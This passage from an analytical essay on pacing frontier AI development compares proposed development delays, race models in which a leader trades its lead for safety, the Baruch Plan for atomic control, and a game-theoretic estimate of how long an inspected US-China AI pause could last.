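The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their techniques while they wait and use the improvements in the postponed run. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A waiting period has more effect if it applies to every new AI model, since each generation then contributes less to the next. Even so, researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

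Both sets of estimates come from one group's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, none of the measures would gain the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving in fog near a precipice. After reading the new proposals, he changed the reduced speed in his comparison from 50 to 85 kilometres an hour.

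The six-week delay may be better judged by what Anthropic does with the time than by how many days it postpones danger. If the company makes the next model's weights much harder to steal, that work will protect the model whenever dangerous capabilities arrive. The delay may also reduce Anthropic's research lead only slightly, for the same reason that it postpones danger so little. The main drawback would be selling the next model later.

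OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. For example, developers held at a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.

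Amodei and Lifland disagree most about whether a country can slow down safely on its own. Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Lifland replies that the necessary slowdown is far longer than the lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

### When a lead makes a race safer

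A leader with time to spare may use it to advance further instead of making its systems safer. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. More safety makes a team slower, but the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

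A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The number *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, measured in the same units as safety. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

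*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that this allows. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. At that level of enmity, doubling the lead to 0.4 would allow complete safety.

This result depends on the leader knowing that it is ahead. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety, and the real leader does not use its advantage. But in the model, teams that discover they are almost level cut safety close to zero, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information increased the danger overall.

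Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) model how the effect of uncertainty depends on how decisive a race is, meaning how far a small advantage determines the winner. In the model from *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, developers who ignore safety tend to win short races. In longer races, accidents have more time to set them back.

The value of a lead also depends on whether the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. If it can, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model is 80 per cent when both countries race at full speed, and 29 per cent when the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research. If it can't, the chance is 99 per cent without the pause and 94 per cent with it. The high risks are assumptions of the scenario, but the comparison shows how little a leader's own caution may achieve if a careless follower carries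 on.

Applied to AI companies, these models distinguish between hiding techniques and hiding capabilities. If a company hides its techniques but reveals how capable its AI systems are, rivals know how far behind they are but not how to catch up. If companies also hide their unreleased systems, the leader may be unsure that it has any time to spare, because a rival may have a better one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved towards revealing their progress but not their methods. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, because Anthropic removed information it said could speed up other developers. Revealing progress could help a clear leader slow down, but could make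 a close race worse.

### What the United States did with four years

The United States used part of its 49-month monopoly on the atomic bomb to seek international control. On 14 June 1946, 11 months after the first American test, Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its own once the system was working. Baruch insisted that no country could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating.

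Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then settle the details of control. At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

The American lead made it hard to agree on whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have accepted inspection and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it had a reliable way to check what the Soviet Union was doing. A different American offer might have had a better chance, but Stalin had made the bomb a crash programme ten months before Baruch presented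 his plan, and may have been unwilling to stop on any terms.

The monopoly brought limited military advantages too. The United States had parts for only nine bombs in July 1946 and about 50 in July 1948. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but the first to arrive could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949, and the Western allies defeated it by flying in supplies. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from going further, though this is hard to prove.

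American officials also overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. A government that expects its rival to need another four years has less reason to hurry negotiations or accept a compromise it dislikes.

An AI leader would have to negotiate much faster than the United States did. The United States took 11 months just to present its plan, which would use up nearly all of the six-to-12-month lead that Amodei thinks American developers have. A Chinese developer six months behind would also be in a stronger position than the Soviet Union, which had no bomb in 1946, because it would already have a powerful model.

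The longer a pause in AI development holds, the less time inspectors could have to discover a violation. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding compute, so either could advance faster if it secretly resumed. Although the visible gap between them stays the same, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years.

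Gan estimates how long such an agreement could last by giving each outcome an invented value. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and cheating is worth 3.2 if the other side does not find out in time. If inspectors discover secret programmes at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance that they miss one for *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Cheating does not pay as long as

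2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2e^(−*mw*), or *mw* ≥ 0.383.

Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. That limits *m* to 0.056, so inspectors need at least 6.9 months to detect cheating. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, and the agreement is no longer worth its cost. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign it if monitoring cost twice as much.

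The Baruch Plan would have dealt with the equivalent problem by putting fissile material production under international control, whereas Gan's agreement leaves the growing stock of chips under national control. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months, so a pause that also limited new chips should last longer.
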